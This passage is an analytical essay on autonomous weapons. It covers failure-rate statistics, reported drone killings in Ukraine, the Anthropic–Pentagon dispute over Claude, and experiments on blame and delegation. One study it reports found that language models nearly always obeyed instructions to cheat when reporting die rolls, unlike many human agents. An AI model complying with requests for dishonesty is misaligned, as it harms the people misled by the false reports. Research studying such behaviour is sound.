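In 2021, the ICRC went further and proposed banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used in a way that prevents people from "sufficiently" understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. This ban is separate from its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so it would also apply to weapons that attack only vehicles or buildings.

A drone with a good record in the desert would be legal there, but the words "or used" mean that an army couldn't send it into an orchard without first finding out how it behaves among trees. The ban would probably cover most weapons that keep learning on missions. It wouldn't cover a drone just because it sometimes fails, as long as its operators know how often and how badly it does.

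Requiring people to be able to explain a weapon's effects is harder to justify. If engineers must be able to say why the software classified each object as it did, the requirement could rule out a very reliable drone and permit a less reliable one that follows simple rules. Requiring that investigators be able to work out what went wrong after an accident is more reasonable, because if they can't, the army won't know whether to ground its other drones.

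The ban would sometimes forbid a launch with high expected value. If holding fire would be a disaster for the town, the colonel might do better to launch a drone she barely understands. The word "sufficiently" might allow for some such cases, but if it allows for too many, the ban adds little to the existing rules against indiscriminate attacks.

A fairly strict rule may still be better than leaving each commander to decide, because the commander who most needs a weapon is also most likely to persuade herself that she understands it. The Kahan Commission thought the advantages of using the militia had distracted Sharon from a danger that was obvious to others, and an officer whose town is under fire could easily make the same mistake about a machine.

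## Whether the odds of failure can be estimated

On the figures used so far, the colonel may launch her drone near a farmhouse only if it fails less than 12.5% of the time. Its test report gives a failure rate of 2%, but that comes from only a hundred runs, all on a test range where nobody was trying to fool the drone.

### How much a test record can support

Suppose engineers run a drone n times and it never fails. Its failure rate could still be above zero, since a drone that fails once in a thousand runs will usually get through fifty without a mistake. Statisticians therefore ask how high the rate would have to be before a clean record became surprising. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

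p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ **3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. By this rule, 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The shortcut is slightly too pessimistic for small samples. For ten clean runs it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The 95% means that a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had at most about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. It doesn't mean that the drone has a 95% chance of being as good as claimed. If an army tests 40 designs that all fail 1% of the time, about two of them will complete 300 runs without a failure by luck, and the manufacturers will advertise those two.

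The colonel's drone failed in 2 of 100 trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6.2%. That is well below the threshold for the farmhouse. But if the nearest building is a full school, the threshold is only 2.9%, and the trials can't rule out a failure rate twice that.

For a single launch, the colonel can use her best estimate of the failure rate instead of an upper bound. Expected value falls in a straight line as the probability of failure rises, so only the average of the possible rates matters. Near the school, however, even the best estimate is disputable. Two failures in 100 runs is 2%, which is below the exact threshold of 2.88%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 3/102, or 2.94%, just above the threshold. Whether the launch passes MacIntosh's test therefore depends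 on which of these two respectable methods she uses. To bring the upper bound below the school threshold, she would need about 220 runs with only those two failures.

### Why war breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the missions to come. Suppose a drone completes 300 runs without failure, all in clear air. The rule gives a 1% bound on its failure rate, but only for clear air. If one mission in ten takes place in smoke, where the drone fails 40% of the time, its failure rate in use is at least 4%.

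Unlike the weather, the enemy responds to the drone. Once the rocket crews notice that drones go astray in smoke, they will burn tyres before every salvo. If eight missions in ten now take place in smoke, the failure rate rises to at least 32%, although the drone is unchanged. In war, the enemy chooses many of the conditions that testers control on a range, and he has every reason to pick the worst. He may even prefer a wrong strike to a miss, if a bombed school would turn the colonel's allies against her.

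Armies can better estimate a drone's odds of failure by paying a skilled team to try to defeat it before the enemy does. Fifty test runs against such a team probably give a better estimate than 500 against parked trucks, though the enemy may still find a tactic the team missed.

The rule also assumes the runs are independent. If engineers repeat the same ten scenarios 300 times each, they have 3,000 runs but little more evidence than ten runs would give, so the bound is nearer 26% than 0.1%.

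Drones that share software are not independent in combat either. Suppose 100 soldiers each have a separate 1% chance of shooting at the wrong target, while 100 drones have a 1% chance of sharing a fault that makes all of them strike the wrong object. The expected number of mistakes is one in both cases. The soldiers will probably make at least one mistake, but the chance that they make more than five is below one in a thousand. The drones have a 99% chance of making no mistakes and a 1% chance of making 100.

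If a hundred ruined farms are exactly a hundred times as bad as one, then a small chance of ruining all hundred together has the same expected value as a chance a hundred times larger of ruining one. A hundred ruined farms are probably worse than that, because neighbours can feed one ruined family but not a whole valley. A fault shared by the whole fleet is also harder to find, since the fleet's record looks perfect until something triggers the fault.

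In compensation, engineers who find the fault can repair every drone at once, while nobody can correct a hundred lieutenants overnight. So a commander who has to send many drones should send one first and look at what it hit before deciding about the rest. This would catch a fault that a bad update has introduced into every drone, but not one that only a rare decoy triggers.

### What two combat reports establish

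Combat experience should be better evidence than trials. In 2026, reporters described two cases in which autonomous drones allegedly killed people in Ukraine.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, told journalists in June about a test near Bakhmut some two years earlier. The Ukrainian news site Главком reports the details in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, citing New Scientist. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy everything their software recognised in a set area. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

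Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He makes drones, so he has an interest in people believing they work. Nobody filmed the attack. The follow-up flight would show that the soldiers were dead, but on a contested stretch of front it might not show what had killed them.

Even if everything he says is true, we can't calculate a failure rate from it. He doesn't say what each of the ten drones hit, or whether some hit nothing. The drones also had orders to destroy whatever they found, so no strike on a person could count as a mistake by that standard. And if all ten had hit enemy soldiers, ten successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

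There is more evidence about the second case. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) cites Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team, who say that people programmed the drone to fly to that station and that it then selected its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

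New York Times reporters photographed small Nvidia computers inside two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, calls the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. This does not establish that software chose the target in this strike, because an onboard computer might only help the drone navigate or stay locked on a target that a pilot has picked.

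According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, the drones also had no antennas and sent no radio signals. This makes a remote pilot unlikely, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The claim that software chose the target therefore depends mainly on the drone's code, which Ukrainian officials say showed the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Meduza adds that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

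Even if the Ukrainian account is right, it is unclear what sort of failure this was. On that account, the drone hit a wall on its way to the station, which suggests that the three people died because it navigated badly, not because its software mistook a student for a propane tank. One Ukrainian expert told Kramer that its makers had trained it in virtual reality. If the simulator left out the wall, even thousands of successful runs would be no evidence that the drone could avoid it.

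Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks. If so, a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up a petrol station in a city, and the worst decision was people's choice of target before launch.

Here too, we don't know how many drones were launched. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, but hasn't said how many Russia has sent or what the others hit. Ukraine has run its own tests in Crimea, where no deaths have been reported, but the number of launches hasn't been published. We know about the July strike because people died in it, and we can't estimate how often launches end in disaster from the disasters alone.

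Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, treats both incidents as established, which goes further than the evidence. But he also notes that when a drone flies without a radio link in a jammed area, nobody can check afterwards what it saw or what it aimed at, which explains why the evidence is so poor. Armies want autonomous drones most in those areas. An army could still fit the drone with a recorder that survives the explosion, or send a second drone to film the strike. If it does neither, it has no combat record to rely on, however many drones it has launched.

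### How often soldiers get it wrong

Defenders of autonomous weapons often say that machines need only be better than soldiers, but there is no accepted figure for how often soldiers fire at the wrong target. The existing figures measure other things.

According to official American figures, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. That 24% is a share of deaths, not an error rate. The Iraqis killed few Americans, so the share would have been high even if American gunners had hardly ever been mistaken. To find out how often they were mistaken, we would need to know how many times they fired and how many times they rightly held fire.

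Individual accounts show more clearly how such mistakes happen. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

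Three sources agreed and were all wrong. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be only one in a thousand. But men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see an enemy when something moves. If that happened here (Ramos doesn't say that it did), the chance of a shared mistake was much closer to one in ten. So people, like drones that share software, can all fail for the same reason.

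We can't calculate an error rate from his account of one mistake, because we don't know how many platoon leaders had three sources agree and were right. Those leaders would have had little reason to write about it.

Ramos concludes that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, because it is chaotic and the enemy hides among civilians. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude. He also says that software that compared the sensor reports and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. His position seems reasonable, but his own mistake supports only the claim about software. It shows that people need help, not whether a machine deciding alone would have done better or worse.

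Even good error rates for both could mislead, because armies give people and machines different work. Suppose drones make twice as many mistakes as soldiers everywhere, but mostly fly over open country, while soldiers do most of the fighting in towns:

| | Errors in open country | Errors in towns | Share of missions in towns | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1% | 4% | 80% | 3.4% |
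| Drones | 2% | 8% | 10% | 2.6% |

A general who looked only at the last column would send the drones into towns and double the number of mistakes there.

Human and machine errors are also counted differently. Engineers log every run of a drone on a test range, but a tired soldier who fires at a shadow and misses may never report it. The Cipher Brief notes that, in Gaza, people have already rubber-stamped the targets that software recommended. When analysts approve every target, their error rate is the same as the software's, so there is no separate human rate to measure.

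A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same scenes and the same time to decide. It would include scenes from towns and from the twentieth hour of a battle. Simpson and Müller hold that robots must put civilians at less risk than soldiers would. Showing that robots meet this condition would take at least this much evidence, and Simpson and Müller offer no such figures.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

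If combat records don't provide the odds of failure, a commander might ask the software's developers. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons, partly on grounds of reliability.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He allows that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and says the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable. A person close to the company said the models behave unpredictably in novel scenarios, which in a weapon could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO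 says*).

In a Pentagon memorandum issued on 9 January, Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the memorandum's heading on responsible AI, he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

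The two sides met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's capabilities. He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

The Pentagon responded to the claim about reliability by arguing about who should decide, not by offering a better estimate. Its argument has some merit, since a blanket ban in a contract also covers settings where a model might be reliable enough, such as an empty stretch of sea, and officers know more than a software company about where they will fight. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said its exceptions covered only broad areas of use. But officers who overrule a manufacturer's warning need their own evidence, and the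 silence of other suppliers is not evidence that their models work.

The courts did not settle the question of reliability. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and in August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model (one whose inner workings can't readily be inspected). In a separate case under a different statute, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action on 25 September (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October, former officials asked that court to reconsider (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

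Anthropic's warning deserves some weight because the company knows its model and risked a $200 million contract by giving it, though it also gains from a reputation for caution. But Amodei's statement gives no failure rate, and it concerns large general-purpose models. A drone that looks for rocket launchers can run on much simpler software, and the minicomputers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each. The colonel can't judge how good her launcher detector is from what Amodei says about Claude or from another supplier's confidence.

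### Choosing without known odds

Suppose the colonel's drone has flown only in the desert, and she now needs it over an orchard beside the farmhouse. One engineer expects it to fail there 3% of the time and another expects 20%. Both have sensible reasons, and there is no time for trials. As before, success is worth 40, hitting the farmhouse is worth −200, and using the cellars is worth 10.

| Rule | Chance of failure she assumes | Value of launching | Decision |
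|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two estimates | 11.5% | 12.4 | Launch |
| Use the worst credible estimate | 20% | −8 | Use the cellars |
| Demand a margin, so that the average is at most half the threshold | 11.5%, against a limit of 6.25% | 12.4 | Use the cellars |
| Limit the area so that a failure costs at most 10 | 20% | 30 | Launch |

Averaging fits MacIntosh's view most naturally, but a small change in the weights can reverse the result, and an officer who wants to launch can easily find weights that let her. The colonel gave the engineers equal weight only because she had no reason to prefer either. If she gives the pessimist 60% of the weight, the estimate rises to 13.2%, which is above the threshold, and she should use the cellars.

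Using the worst credible estimate removes that temptation. Economists call this kind of rule maxmin expected utility, because it picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Smith's doctor Harry reasoned similarly. He had no odds to work with, so he chose to do nothing because that ruled out the loss of a hand.

The rule is only fair if the colonel applies it to every option. Holding fire may be worth 10 if the cellars hold, but an officer who has inspected them thinks they might collapse under shelling, which would make holding fire worth −60. The worst case for launching is −8, which is now much better than the worst case for holding fire. Cautious people tend to imagine the worst outcome of using the machine and the best outcome of not using it.

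An estimate is credible if somebody can give evidence for it, such as a similar sensor's poor results among trees. Credibility matters because any drone could conceivably fail every time, so a commander who used the worst imaginable estimate could never launch anything. The colonel should ask both engineers for their evidence before she accepts either number.

A margin suits a commander who has a decent estimate but suspects that it is too optimistic. Setting the limit at half the threshold is arbitrary, but an army could choose the margin from experience. If its last several weapons failed three times as often in combat as in trials, it should multiply the trial rate by at least three. The colonel's original 2% then becomes 6%, which is still acceptable near the farmhouse but far too high near the school. A margin will also lead her to refuse some launches that are worth making. If the drone's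 true failure rate in the orchard is 3%, refusing to launch loses 22.8 in expected moral value, more than half the value of silencing the battery.

Limiting the area and time is often the best response, because it reduces how much the colonel needs to know. Suppose she confines the search to the far end of the orchard, where the worst the drone could do is burn an empty barn, an outcome she values at −10. Launching is then better than the cellars at any failure rate below 60%, so the engineers' disagreement no longer matters. A short flight also gives the enemy less time to adapt and civilians less time to wander in.

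But the limit can fail. A boundary in the drone's software depends on the same kind of code that she doesn't trust, whereas a four-minute battery will bring the drone down even if the software gets its position wrong. She must also consider the drone's whole route. According to the Ukrainian account, people had confined the drone at Zaporizhzhia to one petrol station, but it killed three people before it got there.

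If the commander can't limit the harm, and launching would be worse than the alternative on the worst credible estimate, she should normally not launch. She then has to get people into the cellars, check that the cellars will hold, and have the drone tested in an orchard. Otherwise she will have to rely on the same two guesses the next time a battery opens fire.

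## What delegating does to the person who delegates

A drone's failure rate doesn't account for how using the drone affects the officer who launches it. Delegating the killing may protect her from lasting distress, but it may also make her less careful, which would put the villagers at greater risk than the trials suggested.

### Sparing the conscience

MacIntosh counts protecting people from the harm of having to kill as a reason to delegate. He imagines that some people must die to save many others, and that whoever kills them will develop crippling post-traumatic stress, or will grow coarser and more likely to do evil later. He thinks it would be better for a machine to do the killing. A commander has a related problem because she repeatedly orders deaths. He thinks she can avoid moral fatigue only by leaving others to decide exactly whom to kill and when. If a lieutenant makes those decisions,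 the burden may pass to him, but a machine has no conscience to harm.

MacIntosh also thinks one terrible decision can be better than many. He compares two ways of stopping a small roomful of people to save a larger number. One is to throw in a grenade. The other is to run around the room at superhuman speed pushing shrapnel into people, choosing whom to kill and whom only to wound. The injuries are the same, but he finds the second method worse. Over a large area, he would hand the task to a machine that strikes more or less at random, so that the commander makes only one troubling decision. He limits this to people who are equally liable to attack. If the commander knows that one of them is a psychopath and another is unlikely to harm anyone again, he wants her to choose between them. In battle, though, she seldom knows whether people are equally liable, and using a machine that strikes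 at random gives her no reason to find out.

The expected-value test should include psychological harm to soldiers. In the farmhouse example, each extra percentage point in the chance of failure lowers the expected value by 2.4. The colonel should therefore send a drone that is one point less reliable than a platoon if sparing the soldiers that harm is worth more than 2.4, or 6% of the value of silencing the battery. Preventing a soldier's suicide could easily be worth that much. But the villagers would then face a greater risk of death for the sake of the soldiers' mental health, which would be hard to justify to them unless the soldiers were in serious danger of breaking down.

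### The firing squad

In a firing squad, several people shoot at once so that nobody knows whose bullet killed the prisoner. MacIntosh imagines a similar arrangement in which several operators each launch a drone at the same target. If they could watch and recall their drones, they might work out whose was going to kill. Each might then recall his own, leaving the target alive, or the last to realise might be too late to recall his and have to face the guilt alone. MacIntosh thinks it may be better for them not to find out.

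This arrangement can increase the expected harm. If five operators launch where one would do, and each drone has an independent 2% chance of hitting a farmhouse, the expected loss rises from 4 to 20. Even if five drones were certain to destroy the battery, the attack would be worth only 20, compared with 35.2 for a single drone. Operators who don't watch also can't call off a drone that is heading for the wrong building. An army could avoid most of these problems by arming only one of the five drones, not telling the operators which, and having an officer who didn't launch any of them watch all the cameras.

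The operators would still be equally responsible, because each knowingly joined in the killing and chance determined whose drone carried the warhead. The arrangement only spares them from knowing which of them killed.

### Distress that fits the act

Filler thinks guilt restrains a commander the next time she considers using force. If so, sparing her conscience weakens that restraint, a drawback MacIntosh doesn't consider. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, quotes a related worry from Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons. Scharre accepts that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer if machines did the killing, which would be better on a purely utilitarian view. But he thinks someone should bear the moral burden of war, and asks "what sort of people would we be?" if we gave it to machines.

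Distress can seem right even when the person who feels it is not at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example of a truck driver who unavoidably runs over a child who darts into the road. We would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt no regret. David Sussman, another philosopher, adds that the driver should resist our attempts to exonerate him, although we would be wrong to resent him.

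This is a good reason to want the colonel to feel regret if her drone kills the farmer's family, but not to want her to become suicidal. An army can try to prevent the illness that MacIntosh describes without trying to stop its officers from regretting what they have done. It is harder to say whether distress restrains people, since killing makes MacIntosh's coarsened soldier less restrained.

Alexander, an American naval officer, doubts that machines would reliably spare anyone moral injury, the damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. He argues that operators may become "enmeshed" with their weapons and so feel responsible for what a weapon does by itself.

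Alexander gives three reasons. The first draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who thinks a chimpanzee and the stick it uses to reach a banana act as a single unit. Alexander suggests that a Marine may relate to his rifle in this way, and an operator to an autonomous weapon. Second, he points to bomb-disposal soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots, sometimes held something like funerals for them, and on rare occasions risked their lives to protect them. Third, he compares the operator to Williams's driver, and to the owner of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while the owner is riding in it.

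The comparison with the driver is the most convincing. Latour's idea is a way of describing tools, and Alexander admits it doesn't prove his case. Mourning a robot is also quite different from feeling guilty about what it did.

Alexander's evidence from drone crews is suggestive. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between pilots of remotely piloted and manned aircraft, and others found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. So physical distance doesn't seem to protect people much. But these crews decide to fire, and they see their targets on high-definition screens. Once the colonel has launched her drone, she may neither decide to fire nor see the target. Alexander has no data on people who operate autonomous weapons and calls his argument a theoretical exploration.

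If he is right, the colonel will suffer even if she delegates, and delegating will ease her conscience less than MacIntosh hopes. If he is wrong, she will suffer less but may also lose some of her caution. Either way, it wouldn't make sense to count all the relief as a benefit and ignore its effect on her later decisions. Her feelings also don't settle whether she is to blame, since a careful officer may feel worse than a reckless one.

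### Acting through someone else

A commander may also care what other people will think of her. Economists have used money-sharing games to test how delegation affects this.

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which some people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, the people hiring tended to choose the agents who gave least. They could therefore get a selfish result without dividing the money selfishly themselves.

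Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested who gets punished when a decision can be delegated. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly (five each) or unfairly (nine each for himself and player B, one each for the two receivers), or let B choose. One receiver could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others. In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. The main version had 144 participants and the die version 132.

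| How the unfair division came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it (main version) | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut A's punishment by more than two-thirds, and delegating to a die cut it by about a third. The A players took advantage of this, and 56% delegated to B when the receivers could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the receivers never learned to punish delegators more.

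### Less blame, deserved or not

Some of this reduction is fair. Creating a 40% chance of an unfair division is less bad than making one certain, so we might expect a player who does so to get about 40% of the punishment. A player who used the die lost about 1.5 points, averaged over good and bad rolls, which is roughly in line with 40% of the full 4.64-point punishment, or about 1.9 points.

A was punished much less for delegating to a person than for using the die. The B players also chose unfairly 40% of the time, so the receivers faced the same risk. (They didn't know this figure, but people in a separate session guessed 34%.) A's risk-taking was no more excusable than with the die, but A lost only about 0.7 points on average, less than half of the 1.7 points that 40% of 4.27 would give. The main difference was that the receivers could punish somebody else.

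Trusting a person to be fair may be better than leaving the matter to chance if A had reason to trust B, but these players were strangers. Similarly, if the colonel sends a platoon with a record of looting, the lieutenant's guilt doesn't reduce hers. People may blame her less because they are angrier with him, but she took the same risk whether or not he deserves prison.

It is unclear whether people would treat an autonomous weapon more like player B or more like the die. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) gave survey participants a story in which an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot could either strike a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancel the strike, risking a terrorist attack. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) summarises research of this kind and reports that many people are inclined to judge machines'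 decisions morally and expect machines to follow the same norms as people.

Many people therefore don't think of these machines as dice. If they think a drone can do wrong, they may direct some of their anger at it, as the receivers did at B. But people can hold a pilot and a machine to the same norms and still blame them differently for the same violation. The story also compares a pilot with a machine, whereas the colonel's case requires comparing an officer who sent a pilot with one who sent a machine.

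### Giving a machine vague instructions

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. In their first study, 597 Americans each had ten die rolls to report and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to report them, in one of three ways.

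| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second study with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

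Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who moved it slightly towards profit counted as a cheat. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the main results held when Köbis and colleagues instead measured how high the reports were. They think people cheat more with vague instructions because such instructions let them avoid telling the machine to lie.

A third study suggests that the vagueness of the instructions matters more than whether they go to a machine. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and by their own classification about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people requested more cheating from machines than from other people.

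About half the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although they were paid to comply. The language models, which newer ones have since replaced, nearly always obeyed. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating in strong terms reduced their obedience most, but usually didn't eliminate it. This matters for the colonel who sends a platoon because he wants to terrorise a village. His lieutenant might refuse, whereas software that only recognises targets has no way to do so.

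### Whether officers would behave the same way

A person who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, about 25 cents more than an honest person would on average. Many people who would cheat a researcher out of 25 cents would never risk killing a farmer. Officers also have training and a legal duty to protect civilians. An inquiry may examine their reasons more carefully than a student with seven punishment points to assign would.

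The players in the sharing games also had different motives from the colonel's. They delegated partly because they wanted the unfair division, while she doesn't want her drone to hit a farmhouse. The games are therefore better evidence about a commander who privately hopes for an atrocity than about one who might be careless.

On the other hand, the receivers in Zurich knew who had made each decision and could punish him at once, which a farmer's family usually can't do. An officer may therefore find it easier to avoid blame than the students did.

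Delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group shares the risk of a loss. So the experiments can't show how much less careful an officer would be, or that every officer would be less careful. They do show that some people use delegation to avoid blame, and armies should check whether their officers do.

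### When less blame makes the weapon more dangerous

Suppose the colonel again hears that an update may have damaged her drone. The odds are the same as before, and a technician can still check the drone in twenty minutes, but this time the harm from shelling during the check is 5.

If she expects people to blame the software for any mistake, she may take the danger to the farmhouse less seriously. The second column shows what happens if she treats hitting the farmhouse as a loss of 100 instead of 200.

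| What she does | Value if she counts the full loss | Value if she counts half |
|---|---|---|
| Launches at once | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Checks first, and uses the cellars if the drone is damaged | 25.2 | 26.8 |

She ought to check, but if she counts only half the loss, launching at once looks better. Launching at once raises the chance of hitting the farmhouse from 1.6% to 7.6% with the same drone.

She will also launch more often. The highest failure rate she will accept rises from 12.5% to about 21%, so she will use drones that she should leave on the ground. If she faces this decision fifteen times a month instead of ten, and stops checking, the expected number of strikes on farmhouses rises from 0.16 to 1.14. More launches would raise the total risk even with a reliable drone, and here each launch is also more dangerous.

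MacIntosh's test can take account of this, but its answer depends on who is using it. A general deciding whether to issue drones to a hundred colonels should expect some of them to skip the check, and should use the failure rate that results. The colonel can't argue in the same way that launching was reasonable given that she wasn't going to check, because she should have checked.

Expecting less blame can sometimes improve an officer's decisions. When the colonel feared for her career, as Chomanski expects officers to, her threshold fell to about 5.6%. Halving that fear would raise it to 7.7%, closer to the correct 12.5%. An army whose officers are too frightened to act may benefit if they expect less blame, as long as they don't start to discount the harm to villagers.

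It would be better still to blame officers for their decisions rather than the results. The receivers in Zurich took 1.31 points from a player who delegated if B then chose unfairly, but only 0.24 if B chose fairly, although the player had made the same decision. An army that investigates only disasters also judges officers by results, and one who skips checks will usually go unpunished. The army could instead review a random sample of launches, including successful ones, and discipline anyone who skipped a check that was worth making.

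An army could also make officers' instructions less vague. A commander might set how sure the software must be before the drone strikes. By lowering that setting from 95% to 70%, she might hit more launchers without having to say that she accepts hitting more tractors. The army could require her, before she changes the setting, to sign an estimate of how many wrong strikes each setting will cause.
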